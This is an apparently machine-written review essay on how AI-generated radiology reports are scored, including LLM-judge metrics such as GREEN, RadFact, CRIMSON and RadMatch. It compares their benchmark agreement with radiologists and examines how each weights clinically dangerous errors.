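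In *ReEvalMed*, clinicians reviewed the pairs that Li and colleagues meant to be significant. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but confirming a proposed label is easier than assigning one without knowing what the researchers intended. Many of the published examples, such as a 3-cm mass changed to 8 cm, are more clearly dangerous than a typical added finding on a CT report, so the 29% should not be applied directly to such findings.

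A stricter test would use single-term substitutions, give radiologists the reason for the scan, and ask several of them to judge each edit without knowing its intended label. Researchers could test discrimination on the edits that nearly all the radiologists call significant, and robustness on those that nearly all call harmless. They could report the disputed edits separately, since no score can match the judgments of radiologists who disagree.

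## Can language models judge which errors matter?

A language model judge can recognise that "effusion" and "pleural fluid" mean the same thing and that "left" and "right" do not, so it should avoid most failures of word-matching scores and clinical-finding extractors. But it also has to decide whether each difference would change the patient's care, which radiologists find hard too. In recent tests, most judges flagged nearly every dangerous candidate report, but many also flagged a large share of the harmless ones.

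### How GREEN counts errors

GREEN uses the same six error categories as ReXVal. A language model reads both reports, lists the errors in each category as clinically significant or insignificant, and lists the findings that match. A program then calculates

GREEN = M / (M + E)

M is the number of matched findings and E is the number of significant errors. If nothing matches, the score is 0. Insignificant errors don't lower the score, so it depends heavily on which errors the model classifies as significant. To build that model, Ostmeier and colleagues had GPT-4 annotate 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, then trained a smaller open model to reproduce its annotations.

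In one of these pairs, the location of lung infiltrates changes from the "upper middle" to the "upper dorsal" right field. GPT-4 counted one significant location error and three matched findings, which gives a score of 0.75. It didn't mention that the description of the infiltrates had also changed from "faint" to "subpleural".

On ReXVal, GREEN's score agrees with radiologists' total error counts with a Kendall's tau of 0.63. Adding up all the errors GREEN's model lists gives 0.79. The score's formula probably loses agreement because it ignores insignificant errors and because matched findings dilute the effect of significant errors.

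Ostmeier and colleagues also asked two radiologists which of two candidate reports they preferred. GREEN scores matched their preference in 62% of cases and the plain error count matched it in 57%, a difference well within the margin of error. When GPT-4 chose between the reports directly, its choice matched theirs only 23% of the time. Applying the GREEN formula to GPT-4's own error counts raised this to 68%.

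GREEN is weakest at counting location errors. Its count of significant location errors differed from the radiologists' average by 0.21 per report, while individual radiologists' counts differed by 0.13 to 0.16. This comparison slightly favours the radiologists because the average includes each one's own count.

### How RadFact checks each statement

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduced RadFact, which splits the candidate and reference reports into statements with one finding each. A language model then decides whether the other report supports each statement, without sorting errors into types. Precision is the share of the candidate's statements that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's statements that the candidate supports.

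One statement can support another without being supported by it. "Persistent consolidation in the left lung base" supports "left basilar consolidation", but the shorter statement doesn't support the longer one because it leaves out that the consolidation has persisted.

The table applies both scores to the earlier example, "There is a large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax is seen." It assumes that the model reads everything correctly and counts each dangerous mistake as one significant error.

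| Candidate report | Clinical meaning | GREEN | RadFact precision | RadFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a large left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax is seen. | Wrong side | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| There is a large right pleural effusion. Pneumothorax is seen. | Invented pneumothorax | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| There is a right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax is seen. | Size left out | 0.5 or 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
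| Sizeable pleural effusion on the right. Pneumothorax absent. | Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both scores rank the full rewrite above the two dangerous reports, unlike BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. But an error still lowers both scores less when the report is longer. If a report listed ten findings and put one on the wrong side, GREEN and both RadFact figures would be 0.9.

The result also depends on how the model describes the mistake. If it treats the wrong side as two errors, an invented left effusion and an omitted right one, GREEN falls to 0.33. RadFact avoids that problem but doesn't weigh errors by significance, so leaving out the word "large" lowers recall as much as leaving out the whole effusion.

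Llama 3 70B, the model that Bannur and colleagues used for RadFact, correctly judged whether a statement was supported 92% of the time. Scoring a report takes six or seven of these judgments on average, so if mistakes were independent, the model would make at least one in about two in five reports. On ReXVal, RadFact's agreement with radiologists is 0.59 for all errors and 0.62 for significant ones.

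GREEN and RadFact both do worse on newer data. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested them on RadEvalX, a set of 100 chest X-ray reports written by one system, with error counts that two radiologists agreed on. GREEN's tau was 0.45 and RadFact's was 0.48. On RadEvalExpert, GREEN's was 0.18, and RadFact's was 0.15 on a subset of 200 reports. Huang and colleagues ran RadFact with a smaller model than the original one, which may have lowered its results.

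### Most judges catch dangerous errors and flag harmless wording

In June 2026, *Beyond Scalar Scores* reported a test of eight language models on the 200 dangerous and 200 harmless pairs in *ReEvalMed*. Each model had to list the errors in the candidate report and label them critical, significant or insignificant. One critical or significant error was enough to classify the pair as dangerous, so correct findings elsewhere in the report could not offset it.

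The study also tested a two-step version. The model first listed the differences, then judged the significance of each in a separate call, using criteria for that type of error.

| Judge | Dangerous pairs caught, one step | Harmless pairs accepted, one step | Dangerous pairs caught, two steps | Harmless pairs accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
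| LingShu-32B | 99.5% | 64.0% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 100.0% | 23.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 49.0% | 9.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |

With the one-step prompt, GPT-5.1 missed three of the 200 dangerous pairs but accepted only 85 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 17 dangerous pairs and accepted 168 harmless ones, the best balance of any model tested. Qwen3-8B missed seven dangerous pairs but accepted only 16 harmless ones.

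The figures for harmless pairs may be too low, because the study counts a pair as harmless only if the model lists at least one insignificant error and nothing worse. A model that correctly reported no errors would get no credit. Over-penalising alone does not easily explain MedGemma-4B's one-step results, since the model would have had to flag harmless pairs far more often than dangerous ones.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One pair labeled "harmless" changes "a possible infiltrate is suggested" to "an infiltrate is likely present". Another adds "minimal effusions may exist" to a report that had ruled out only larger ones. A cautious radiologist might object to calling either change harmless.

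Judges also did much better on simpler text. On 50 pairs made from Open-i, a collection of mostly short chest X-ray reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified every pair correctly, and Qwen3-8B accepted 76% of the harmless ones. *AgentsEval* describes another exception, a judge that divides the work among several language model agents. It gave consistently high scores to three paraphrased versions of each report and clearly lower scores to versions with three inserted errors, though three errors are easier to notice than one.

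### Why 19% is worse than guessing

BLEU and similar scores return a number, so to compare them with the judges, the study counted pairs scoring below a threshold as dangerous and the rest as harmless. Raising the threshold catches more dangerous pairs but also flags more harmless ones. The study tried every threshold, took the worse of the two groups' results each time, and kept the threshold where that result was best.

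| Score | Dangerous pairs caught | Harmless pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| BERTScore | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| RaTEScore | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| CheXbert | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| AlignScore | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| RadFact (using GPT-5.1) | 80.0% | 56.0% |

Random scores would classify about 50% of each group correctly. BLEU's 19% means that 81% of the dangerous pairs scored at or above the threshold and 81% of the harmless pairs scored below it. A randomly drawn dangerous pair would therefore score higher than a randomly drawn harmless pair at least 66% of the time (0.81 × 0.81). Treating a high BLEU score as a warning would classify 81% of each group correctly.

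That would be a poor rule in practice, because part of the reversal comes from the missing context in *ReEvalMed*'s harmless pairs.

The missing context may also have hurt GREEN. If a text contains only one finding and the model wrongly classifies a harmless rewording as a significant error, no findings match and the score is 0, whereas a text with one dangerous error and three correct findings gets 0.75. GREEN's average of 47.5% across the two groups is indistinguishable from guessing. CRIMSON, which weights errors by severity, scored much higher, at 75.0% and 80.5%.

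### Separating detection from significance

The two-step version was meant to stop a model from treating every difference as important. It worked for GPT-5.1, which accepted 69.5% of harmless pairs instead of 42.5% and caught only slightly fewer dangerous ones. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer harmless pairs, down from 84.0% to 51.0%. Gemini 3 Pro accepted more harmless pairs but missed 35% of the dangerous ones. *Beyond Scalar Scores* concludes that the second step mostly trades one kind of error for the other.

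One possible reason is that separate decisions give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the first step lists five harmless differences, and the second has a 10% chance of calling each one significant. If those decisions are independent, the judge will flag 41% of such pairs. Formatting failures may also have contributed. In the two-step test, Gemini 3 Pro and LingShu-32B often gave answers that fit none of the listed error types.

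An error's significance may also depend on the report's other errors. In the CT benchmark by Corbière and colleagues, radiologists judged 83% of invented findings insignificant when the candidate report had one or two inserted errors, but only 65% when it had five to seven. The second-step prompt includes both full reports, so a model could take the other errors into account, but it has to judge one difference at a time.

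### From missing a "no" to flagging a synonym

Earlier prompts often asked for a single similarity score, and models typically failed in the opposite way. Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah (2025), in *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*, used Llama 3.1 to make copies of reports with one negation changed, for example from "back muscle spasm" to "no back muscle spasm". They then asked four small models to rate the similarity of each pair out of 10, focusing on technical content instead of phrasing.

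| Model | Identical reports | One negation changed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | 9.3 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| BioMistral | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.2 |

Llama 3.1 lowered its score the most for the negation, but still gave 8 or more to a report that denied the muscle spasm. Llama 2 took 2 points off identical reports and only another 0.2 for the negation. These small penalties are more striking because some edits changed more than intended. Two of the three published examples reverse two statements, and one of those introduces a false finding of pressure on a nerve.

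Pearson and colleagues also compared 115 drafts by junior radiologists with the versions that senior colleagues had corrected. After rounding, Llama 3.1's similarity score matched the radiologists' score in 43% of cases, compared with 57% for a simple count of shared words. The match rate rose to 67% when the researchers asked Llama 3.1 whether each shared medical term had the same context in both reports and calculated a score from the answers. They adjusted the weights in that calculation partly to fit the radiologists' scores, so the improvement may be smaller on new reports.

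The two kinds of failure may partly reflect what the models were asked to do. A model asked to rate overall similarity may average over everything that matches, much as BERTScore does. *Beyond Scalar Scores* instead asked the model to identify all the errors, which may have encouraged it to find some. The two studies also used different models, so the prompt may not explain the whole contrast. But Qwen3-8B, which flagged 96.5% of dangerous pairs when asked for errors, is about the same size as Llama 3.1.

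Whether false alarms are worse than missed errors depends on how the score is used. A hospital that screens drafts before a radiologist reads them might tolerate false alarms, since a person will check each one. False alarms do more harm when a developer compares two systems, because they penalise the system whose phrasing differs more from the references.

### Training a judge to tolerate rewording

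*Beyond Scalar Scores* also trained two small models to distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a dangerous and a harmless version of each of 2,000 reports. The models first learned to reproduce the correct error lists, then to prefer the correct severity label over the opposite one.

| Judge | Dangerous pairs caught | Harmless pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one step, before training | 96.5% | 8.0% |
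| Qwen3-8B, one step, after training | 86.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, two steps, after training | 78.5% | 70.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, one step, after training | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| MedGemma-4B, two steps, after training | 66.5% | 90.5% |

After training, Qwen3-8B was more balanced but missed more dangerous errors. The one-step MedGemma-4B improved on both groups but still missed 49 of the 200 dangerous pairs, compared with 17 for the untrained Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two-step MedGemma-4B was already balanced before training, at 67.0% and 67.5%. After training, it accepted far more harmless pairs but still missed a third of the dangerous ones.

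The training data had flaws too. A clinician who reviewed 400 of the pairs flagged 28. In one "dangerous" pair, the two reports were identical. In others, the supposed danger was a note that the image was too blurred to read, which the clinician said would lead only to a repeat scan. Claude had also used the *ReEvalMed* test pairs to write instructions for each type of error. The researchers barred it from reusing those examples, but the training pairs may still resemble the test more closely than real reports would.

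*RadReason* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to give a separate error count and explanation for each of the six ReXVal categories. Training gave more weight to the categories the judge handled worst. This could help with rarer errors such as wrong locations, but the weights reflect how difficult a category is for the judge, not how much harm an error would do.

### Jev and the reversed sentence

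In September 2026, Huang and colleagues tested Jev as a judge, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. For each statement in one report, they asked Jev whether the other report supports it, contradicts it or does not address it.

The sentences come from ReXErr, a collection of chest X-ray reports with inserted errors. Jev compared 8,723 altered sentences and 10,790 unaltered ones with the complete original reports. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen altered sentence gets a higher error probability than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

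| Change to the sentence | AUROC | Errors caught at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Location changed | 0.984 | 89.5% |
| Present finding made absent | 0.977 | 91.9% |
| Severity changed | 0.975 | 84.9% |
| Measurement changed | 0.971 | 89.6% |
| Typing error added | 0.562 | 2.9% |
| Words repeated | 0.485 | 0.3% |

Jev was very good at detecting the changes that word-matching scores miss, and it mostly ignored typing errors. This test provides little evidence of whether it tolerates rewording, because every unaltered sentence appears word for word in the report Jev checked it against. In a separate test comparing synonyms with opposites, Jev gave the synonym version the lower error score in 97.3% of 847 comparisons. That dataset lacked the original sentences, so Huang and colleagues reconstructed the pairs by matching similar texts.

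Jev could still make mistakes on unusual phrasing. It wrongly classified a report describing a left effusion as contradicting the statement "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion."

To score a whole report, Huang and colleagues add up the probabilities that statements are wrong or missing. Because they add rather than average, an error counts as much in a long report as in a short one. But an extra statement that the reference doesn't address, such as one saying that the heart size is normal, can count against the report as much as placing an effusion on the wrong side. With one question per statement, Jev's agreement with total error counts was 0.57 on RadEvalX and 0.40 on RadEvalExpert, higher than GREEN's on both. For significant errors on RadEvalX, Jev and GREEN both scored 0.35.

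Huang and colleagues also asked Jev how serious each error would be and weighted the errors by its answers. On RadEvalX, agreement on significant errors rose from 0.34 to 0.40, which could be chance, while agreement on total errors fell by 0.13. Jev can reliably detect a contradiction, but there is much less evidence that it can judge an error's consequences.

### Newer models and other scans

The results on *ReEvalMed* do not show the limit of what a judge can do, because developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) includes some of these later models and goes beyond chest X-rays. The work dates from April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol is among the models added later. One of its two datasets, RaTE-Eval, covers nine types of imaging and 22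 body regions, and experts rated each report in it from 0 to 5.

The VERT prompt asks the model for the same error list as GREEN and an overall score. On RaTE-Eval, its agreement with the experts was 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.45 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and the much older GPT-4.1 mini. More reasoning did not reliably help either. With the GREEN prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement fell from 0.44 without extended reasoning to 0.20 at the highest setting, possibly because the model found more trivial differences when it reasoned longer. These results measure agreement with overall ratings, so a newer model could still be better at spotting a single wrong word.

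On RadEvalExpert, most judges counted too many errors in reports where radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few where radiologists had found more. The overcounting fits the pattern of flagging harmless differences, but some of it is probably statistical, because radiologists' counts are noisy and any second reader will tend to count more errors in reports with unusually low counts.

Bologna and colleagues also inserted known numbers of errors into RaTE-Eval reports. The judges detected most of the invented findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. This is a concern for pertinent negatives, which a candidate report can omit without stating anything false.

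Agreement with experts also varied with the type of scan. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, VERT's agreement was 0.56 for CT scans but 0.36 for CT angiography, which images blood vessels. Qwen3-30B trained on RaTE-Eval had the best result on that dataset, 0.58, but reached only 0.19 on the chest X-rays in RadEvalExpert.

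## How can errors be weighted by clinical harm?

GREEN sorts errors into only two groups, significant and insignificant. Missing a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air squeezes the heart and lungs and can kill within minutes, therefore lowers a report's score as much as missing a nodule that needs another scan in a few months. Severity weights make the missed pneumothorax count for more. Choosing the weights means deciding how many levels of harm there are, which errors belong in each, and how many minor errors equal a severe one.

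### Adding up severity ratings

*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024), an early method, used GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to list the fewest line-by-line edits needed to make a candidate chest X-ray report agree with its reference. The model also rated the severity of the error behind each edit.

| Rating | Points | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 4 | Missing or inventing a tension pneumothorax |
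| Urgent | 3 | Putting a pleural effusion in the wrong place |
| Actionable, not urgent | 2 | A lung nodule that needs follow-up |
| Not actionable | 1 | An old rib fracture |

The points for all the edits add up to the report's score, so a higher score is worse. On ReXVal, the score's correlation with radiologists' total error counts (tau) was 0.70 using GPT-4 and 0.74 using Claude 3 Opus. GREEN's plain error count reached 0.79. This comparison puts severity ratings at a slight disadvantage, because the radiologists' totals count every error equally.

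A more serious problem is that trivial edits add up. When the two reports differed only in phrasing, Claude 3 Opus suggested an average of 3.5 edits per report. It rated most of them "not actionable", but each edit counts for at least one point, so the total averages at least 3.5 points, nearly as many as for a missed tension pneumothorax. GPT-4 suggested an average of 0.75 edits per report.

### How CRIMSON calculates its score

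CRIMSON avoids this by giving some differences no weight. GPT-5.2 extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and assigns each to a level, using a guide that the developers wrote with cardiothoracic radiologists.

| Level | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib at the base of the neck, correctly placed tube |
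| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related wear in the spine |

The model also receives the patient's age and the reason for the examination, if available. For example, calcium in the wall of the aorta is normal for a 75-year-old and has a weight of 0, but in a 25-year-old it is unusual enough that it may count as actionable, with a weight of 0.5.

A candidate report can miss a finding, invent one, or describe a real one incorrectly. CRIMSON checks for eight kinds of descriptive error, including wrong location or side, severity, measurement, certainty and change over time. Each significant descriptive error adds a penalty of 0.5, and each negligible one adds nothing. For example, naming the wrong lung or writing "large" instead of "small" is significant, while writing "apical" instead of "lateral" within the same lobe or "tiny" instead of "small" is negligible.

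If a finding has weight w and its description errors have a total penalty of E, the finding earns

credit = w × w / (w + E)

C is the total credit, F is the total weight of the invented findings, and W is the total weight of the findings in the reference. The raw score is

S = (C − F) / W

If S is zero or more, it is the final score. If S is negative, the final score is −A/(1 + A), where A = F − C. This keeps the score above −1 however many invented findings the candidate contains. If nothing in the reference has any weight, S is 1 if the candidate has no invented findings and −F otherwise.

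A normal template scores 0, or 1 if the reference is also normal. A negative score therefore means the draft is worse than the template.

Suppose the reference report reads, "Right tension pneumothorax. Moderate left pleural effusion." The weights are 1 and 0.5, so W is 1.5. If the candidate report puts the pneumothorax on the left, that finding contributes 1 × 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The effusion contributes its full 0.5, so the score is (0.67 + 0.5)/1.5, or 0.78.

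| What the candidate gets wrong | CRIMSON |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Effusion on the wrong side | 0.83 |
| Pneumothorax on the wrong side | 0.78 |
| Effusion omitted | 0.67 |
| Pneumothorax omitted | 0.33 |
| Both omitted | 0 |

Inventing an emergency lowers the score much more. If the reference contains only the effusion and the candidate adds a tension pneumothorax, S is (0.5 − 1)/0.5, or −1. A is then 0.5, and the final score is −0.33.

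### Is 0.78 too high for a wrong-side emergency?

The argument for a high score assumes that a radiologist will check the draft. *CRIMSON* argues that a draft with the correct finding but a wrong detail still draws the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. A radiologist who reads "left tension pneumothorax" will look for one and should see it on the right. A draft that omits the finding gives no such prompt, so it makes sense to score it below a draft that names the wrong side.

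But the paper's examples of such details are a mild mismatch in severity and an imprecise location, and naming the wrong side of the chest is a more serious mistake than either. If the radiologist doesn't notice it, a doctor could put a needle into the healthy side while the other lung stays collapsed. For the treating doctor, the error amounts to one missed emergency and one false one. CRIMSON would also count the pneumothorax as one missing and one false finding if GPT-5.2 failed to recognise the two statements as the same finding, and the score would then be −0.33 instead of 0.78.

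The comparison with the effusion is harder to defend. Few doctors would prefer a report that puts a tension pneumothorax on the wrong side to one that gets the pneumothorax right but leaves out a moderate effusion, yet the first scores 0.78 and the second 0.67.

The formula produces this ranking because the penalty for a wrong detail is 0.5 however urgent the finding is. One such error removes a third of the credit for an urgent finding, half for an actionable finding, and two thirds for a non-actionable finding. The ranking would reverse only if the penalty were more than 1. No penalty could make the wrong-side report score below one that omits the pneumothorax, because a matched finding always keeps some credit. The formula therefore builds in the assumption that a radiologist will check the draft.

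Like most of the older scores, CRIMSON penalizes an error less when the report has many findings. If the reference's findings had a total weight of 5 instead of 1.5, putting the pneumothorax on the wrong side would lower the score by only 0.07.

### Counting significant errors instead

RadMatch, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in September 2026, gives no partial credit and simply counts errors. It works in three stages:

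1. **Extraction.** A language model reads each report separately and lists its findings, including normal ones. It records each finding's side, measurements, change over time and level of significance.
2. **Matching.** The model pairs findings that concern the same abnormality, even if the reports disagree about its side or whether it is present. A program checks that the model has accounted for every finding, and repeats the step if not.
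3. **Grading.** Fixed rules compare side and presence, and the model grades most other differences, such as severity and diagnosis. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care and minor if the candidate is partly right.

RadMatch uses four tiers of significance. Critical findings are life-threatening, and someone must tell the treating doctor within minutes. Urgent findings, such as pneumonia, need attention within hours or days. Notable findings need follow-up, tests or treatment, and routine findings need none of these.

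RadMatch's main result is the number of errors in the top three tiers. Each error gets the highest tier among the findings involved. For example, "No pulmonary edema" may be routine on its own, but if the reference reports moderate edema, the contradiction counts as an urgent error.

Under these rules, putting the tension pneumothorax on the wrong side is a major error and adds one to the count, as does omitting or inventing a pneumothorax. Omitting the moderate effusion also adds one, so the report with the wrong-side pneumothorax no longer scores better than the other report. RadMatch adds errors instead of averaging them, so an error counts as much in a long report as in a short one.

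The drawback is that the tiers only determine which errors are significant, and the count weights all significant errors equally. Corbière and colleagues give a 7-mm gallbladder polyp as an example of a notable finding, so missing the polyp counts as much as missing the tension pneumothorax. To separate the two cases, a developer can use RadMatch's stored records to count only the critical and urgent errors.

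### When "no pulmonary embolism" goes missing

CRIMSON leaves normal findings out of its score because radiologists differ in which ones they write down, and penalising those differences would add noise. It still penalises a reversal. If the reference is normal and the candidate reports a pulmonary embolism, the candidate has invented an urgent finding and scores −0.5. Omitting the sentence "No pulmonary embolism" doesn't change the score.

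RadMatch counts leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" as a critical error if the doctor was looking for a clot. Hedging is also an error in that case, so "no definite pulmonary embolism" does not match "no pulmonary embolism". If the program doesn't receive the reason for the scan, it doesn't penalize the omission.

CRIMSON's developers wrote its rules for chest X-rays, which rarely show a clot in the lungs, but the same question comes up with "no pneumothorax" after an injury. The three methods each treat its omission differently. In one example that Huang and colleagues included in the FineRadScore prompt, the doctor wanted to know whether an injured patient had a pneumothorax. The candidate report left out the statement that there was none, and the omission is rated "not actionable", the lowest level. RadMatch's instructions put the same statement in the critical tier, and CRIMSON ignores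 it.

Both extremes can be defended. A doctor who sees no mention of a pneumothorax may assume that there isn't one, and in this case would be right. But the doctor can't tell from the omission whether anyone looked for one, and a doctor who needs an answer will have to call the radiologist or open the images.

### Does weighting improve agreement with radiologists?

*CRIMSON* tested its weights on ReXVal by comparing two totals with the radiologists' counts of significant errors. One total counts all the errors CRIMSON found equally, and the other weights them by severity. The table gives Kendall's tau for each of the four groups of 50 candidates.

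| Score used to retrieve the candidates | Unweighted errors | Weighted errors | Final CRIMSON score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert similarity | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| BLEU | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Weighting helped in every group, by 0.04 to 0.08, but the groups are small and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The improvement may also come mostly from the zero weight, which removes benign errors from a total that is meant to match the number of significant errors. The radiologists did not say how much worse one significant error was than another, so this test cannot show whether 1, 0.5 and 0.25 are the right weights.

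The final score did worse than the unweighted count in all four groups, probably because its formula, like GREEN's, mixes the errors with credit for correct findings.

CRIMSON also passed all 30 cases in RadJudge, a test built by CRIMSON's developers. A score passes a case if it ranks several candidate reports in the order that three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on. GREEN passed 10 cases, and no other score passed more than eight. CRIMSON and GREEN passed all three cases about location errors, while the seven word-matching scores and clinical-finding extractors in the test passed none of them.

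Some of the other cases test whether a score shares CRIMSON's design. Three depend on patient details, such as age, that the other scores don't use. Another three require a score not to reward mentions of normal findings. CRIMSON's result of 30 out of 30 therefore shows that it does what its developers intended, but it is weaker evidence that they chose the right rules.

RadPref provides a better test of the relative weights, because its radiologists rated the overall quality of each report. For each pair of candidate reports, Corbière and colleagues compared the difference in score with the difference in the radiologists' ratings. CRIMSON and RadMatch's count of all errors, which ignores severity, both had a tau of 0.64. CRIMSON had the higher Pearson correlation (0.82 against 0.76). RadMatch's whole-number counts tied in 26 of the 100 pairs, which limits how finely it can separate reports.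 When RadMatch counted only significant errors, its tau fell to 0.57, so minor errors evidently affected the radiologists' ratings too.

RadMatch's tiers were more useful on the CT reports in MetricEval-BodyCT, where radiologists considered most errors insignificant. RadMatch's count of significant errors had a tau of 0.45 with the radiologists' count of significant errors, compared with 0.38 for its count of all errors. With the radiologists' count of all errors, its count of significant errors had a tau of 0.40, compared with 0.53 for its count of all errors. The tiers did not help on RadEvalExpert, where most errors are significant, so there was little to filter out. RadMatch's count of all errors agreed slightly better with the radiologists' count of significant errors there (0.57 compared with 0.52), but the difference could be due to chance.

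### One plain question does about as well

Corbière and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They gave both reports to Gemma 4 31B, the language model that RadMatch uses, and asked it to count the clinically significant errors. The table gives the tau for each method.

| Benchmark | Radiologists' count | RadMatch | One question | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | All errors | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
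| RadEvalExpert | Significant errors | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| RadPref | Significant errors | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | Significant errors | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

RadMatch beat CRIMSON on all four benchmarks, but its lead on RadEvalExpert shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 when Corbière and colleagues compared only candidates for the same study. CRIMSON's rules also don't cover the scans in the CT benchmark.

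The single question ranked reports about as well as RadMatch, so splitting the task into three stages did not improve the ranking. The split did help separate significant errors from insignificant ones. On the CT benchmark, the radiologists counted an average of 2.64 errors, of which 0.77 were significant. The single question asked only for significant errors but returned an average of 2.40, while RadMatch returned 1.15. The single question's counts also correlated about equally with the radiologists' counts of insignificant errors (tau 0.46) and significant errors (0.42), whereas RadMatch's counts correlated much less with insignificant errors (0.17) than with significant ones (0.45).

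RadMatch's numbers are not always closer. On RadEvalExpert, the radiologists found 3.94 significant errors per report, the single question 3.43 and RadMatch only 2.18.

RadMatch also produces a record that a radiologist can check. In an audit of 60 studies, three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of its decisions, with each radiologist taking 20 studies. They confirmed 98.5% of the matching decisions and agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were errors of some kind. They agreed less with its ratings of significance. Of the 100 errors that RadMatch rated significant, they kept 75, lowered 21 to insignificant and rejected 4 altogether. They also raised 10 insignificant errors to significant.

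The radiologists could see RadMatch's decision before making their own, which probably made them more likely to agree. They kept a larger share of the significant errors in chest CT reports (23 of 28) than in reports on the abdomen and pelvis (43 of 61).

Severity scores can also vary between runs on the same reports. Corbière and colleagues ran CRIMSON five times and got the same score every time for 62% of the pairs of reports in ReXVal, where one pair's score moved by a full point, and for only 19% in the CT benchmark. Over four runs, RadMatch gave identical counts for 99.5% of the ReXVal pairs and 76% of the CT pairs. However, its averages depend on the language model it uses. On the CT benchmark it found 2.20 errors per report with GPT-6 Astra and 2.91 with GPT-4.1, so developers can compare two systems only if they use the same model for both.

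### Who decides the weights?

So far, the developers of each score have set its weights, with advice from radiologists. FineRadScore's levels come from an earlier dataset in which radiologists corrected reports, and its instructions tell the model to assume patients are in intensive care. CRIMSON adapts the same levels. RadMatch bases its tiers on American College of Radiology guidance on findings that require action, and radiologists reviewed the examples in its prompts.

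These sources give a clinical basis for the levels, but not for the numbers assigned to them. No study of patients shows that missing a tension pneumothorax is twice as harmful as missing a moderate effusion, as CRIMSON's weights imply, or equally harmful, as RadMatch's count implies. Li and colleagues also consulted clinicians and guidelines for *ReEvalMed*, but only to divide errors into significant and insignificant, which doesn't require deciding how many times worse one error is than another.

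The levels also measure urgency, which is not the same as harm. A tension pneumothorax is more urgent than a small lung cancer, but the patient is usually so ill that doctors may recognise it without the report. A small lung cancer may cause no symptoms, so if the report misses it, it may not be found until it has spread. CRIMSON still gives a nodule half the weight of a tension pneumothorax because a nodule can wait longer.

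Guidelines are more helpful for weighting measurement errors. CRIMSON and RadMatch both draw on the Fleischner Society's recommendations for following up lung nodules, yet they can disagree. Suppose a CT report describes a 5-mm nodule and the candidate report gives 7 mm. CRIMSON treats this error as negligible because its rule for nodules under 6 mm counts only differences of more than 2 mm as significant. Under RadMatch's rules, the error is major because it moves the nodule past 6 mm, the size at which follow-up may begin.

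The language model then has to apply the levels, and it often disagrees with individual radiologists. When GPT-5.2 and a radiologist found the same kind of error in a RadPref report, they gave it the same level of significance in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. In CRIMSON, a difference of one level can halve or double a finding's weight, or reduce it from 0.25 to zero. Radiologists also disagree with each other about significance, so better prompts can only partly solve this problem.

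A developer can also weight an error implicitly. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Harrison.ai, introduces a score for the company's own report-writing system and others. The score gives no credit to a candidate report that contradicts the reference about whether a finding is present. But the program removes words for severity and side before it compares the diagnoses, so a candidate that names the wrong side would probably get the same credit as a correct one, giving errors about side a weight of zero.

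Developers could check how much their conclusions depend on these choices by scoring each system under several sets of weights. In the earlier example, CRIMSON gives a higher score to the report with the tension pneumothorax on the wrong side (0.78) than to the one that omits the effusion (0.67). If the penalty for a wrong detail were 2 instead of 0.5, the wrong-side report would score 0.56 and the order would reverse. When changing the weights reverses the ranking of two systems, that ranking depends on a clinical judgment that the developers should state openly.

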